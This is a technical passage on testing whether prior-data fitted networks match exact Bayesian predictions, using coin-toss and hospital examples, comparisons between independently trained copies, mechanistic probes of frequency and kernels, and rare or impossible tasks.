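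The test can also produce false alarms. In the hospital example, suppose the tester adds an invented 80-year-old patient to the table and draws the diagnosis from the model's own prediction. An exact Bayesian correctly treats the invented patient's age as further evidence for the first hospital, so its average prediction for the real patient rises from 0.70 to 0.77. Kobialka and colleagues found substantial drift of this kind in predictions computed exactly, without a trained network. The drift can't occur if the inputs and the labelling rule are independent under the prior, so such priors are safer for this test.

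Feeding a network's samples back into it can also reveal which prior it has learned, provided its training included empty datasets. The tester starts with no tosses, draws the first toss from the network's prediction, adds it to the dataset, draws the second, and so on. The resulting sequences are samples from the network's own prior. The table shows the results of the tests for three rules for predicting coin tosses when the target prior is uniform.

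| Rule | Answer after 7 heads in 10 | Error in nats | Calibrated under the target prior | Drifts on its own samples | Generates ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact for the uniform prior | 0.667 | 0 | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Exact for Beta(10, 10) | 0.567 | 0.021 | No | No | 0.5% |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.057 | Yes | No | 0.1% |

None of the three rules drifts, because each is Bayesian under some prior. Only the exact comparison and the generated sequences distinguish all three.

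### Comparing independently trained copies

When no reference exists, the tester can train several copies of the network from different random starts and different simulated data. Perfect prior-data fitted networks would all give the same probabilities, so any disagreement between copies indicates error. Ordinary networks used as draws from a posterior, however, should disagree. In the OR and XOR example, two such draws should give different answers to f(1,1) about 20% of the time.

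Hülskamp and colleagues use an identity to show how much of the error such a comparison can detect:

average error of the copies = error of their averaged prediction + gain from averaging

Suppose one copy of the network predicts 0.74 after the seven heads and another predicts 0.66. Their errors average 0.0067 nats. The average of their predictions, 0.70, has an error of 0.0026 nats, so averaging reduces the error by 0.0041 nats. The tester can estimate this reduction without knowing the exact answer by comparing the losses of the individual and averaged predictions on simulated data. But if both copies had predicted 0.70, the predictions would have been identical and each would still have had an error of 0.0026 nats.

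Copies can easily share an error. If the architecture can't represent the exact answer, all of them will miss it. If the sampler contains a mistake, all of them will learn it. If a kind of dataset is rare in training, all of them will have been trained on few examples of it. Agreement between copies is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement with an independent reference.

To see whether more training removes the disagreement, Hülskamp and colleagues trained small models on increasing numbers of simulated datasets. The error from having too few datasets fell roughly in inverse proportion to their number, as theory predicts. The disagreement dropped quickly at first but flattened beyond about 10,000 datasets. On real tables, pairs of small TabICLv2 models chose different classes for 9.1% of test rows when the rate began to flatten, and still did so for 7.6% at the largest number of datasets.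 Making the models six times larger lowered the rate only from 7.5% to 5.9%.

Most of the disagreement came from a small share of test rows. Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that these rows are rare under the prior. Rare cases add little to the average training loss, so further training hardly improves the network's predictions on them.

Averaging the copies improved the average log-probability of the correct labels by about 2% to 3% for the smaller models. For eight full-size models with 27.5 million parameters each, the gain was about 0.8% on 170 real classification datasets. This gain stayed about the same while two further stages of training improved every model. Four copies gave about 85% of the benefit of eight. Sampling weights around each trained copy added at most 0.4% more.

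The eight-model average scored 1552 Elo points on the TabArena benchmark, within the margin of error of the official TabICLv2 at 1575. Each model had just over a quarter of the official number of training steps. Training all eight in parallel took an estimated 37% of the official time but about three times as much total computation, and each prediction requires eight times as much computation.

### Looking inside the network

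All the tests so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, looked inside the network for a quantity that a Bayesian would infer from the data, which is how fast the unknown function oscillates. They gave seven networks samples from sine waves and used a linear formula to predict the frequency from the internal activations. The formula explained at least 95% of the variation in frequency in all seven, but only 18% in an untrained network of one type.

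Information can be present in a network without affecting its predictions. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a network on two waves and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. In one model, copying the 16 of the 192 directions most closely related to frequency moved the prediction 68% of the way towards the other wave. Copying 16 random directions moved it 6% of the way.

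That model had trained only on decision trees, which produce step-like functions with no waves. Any network that predicts from examples probably needs to estimate how quickly the function changes, whatever prior it was trained on. Finding such an estimate shows that the network has a useful mechanism, but not that it has the target prior.

A more specific test is to recover a whole kernel. Sharma and colleagues trained a decoder to turn one network's activations into an explicit kernel, which a designer could compare with the intended one. When they replaced the trained network with a random one, the decoded kernel's error was almost 90 times larger for RBF targets, so the decoder relied on what the network had learned. In ordinary Gaussian process regression, the decoded kernel predicted nearly as well as the network on RBF functions, but its squared error was more than twice the network's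 on more complex functions. The decoder handles only kernels that depend on the distance between inputs, and it recovers information the network holds but doesn't explain how attention computes it.

### Rare and impossible tasks

Tests on typical draws from the prior can miss large errors on rare draws, such as ten heads in a row under Beta(10, 10), because rare draws hardly affect the average error. The designer has to construct such datasets and test them separately.

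Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the inputs of their test tasks by 1.5, 2 or 3. The labelling rule still came from the prior, so they could still compute a reference with Markov chains. With 64 or more examples, the networks fell further behind the reference as the inputs grew larger. How often large tables had appeared in training had mattered little on ordinary inputs, but it mattered more on the scaled ones.

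If the prior gives a task probability zero, there is no Bayesian answer to compare the network's predictions with. Suppose the prior contains only threshold units and the data show all four outputs of XOR. No threshold unit can compute XOR, so the evidence is zero and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. A network will still output a prediction, but that prediction depends on its architecture and training, not on the prior. The designer can make the Bayesian answer well defined by giving every possible function a small probability, but this changes the prior.

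Disagreement between copies can at least indicate that a task is unfamiliar. The full-size models had a median disagreement of 0.0011 nats on 30 real datasets within the range of their training, and 0.0043 nats on 38 datasets that were mostly larger or wider than any in training, or had test rows from a later period or a different group. Where the prior defines no answer, however, disagreement does not measure how far any copy is from a correct Bayesian prediction.
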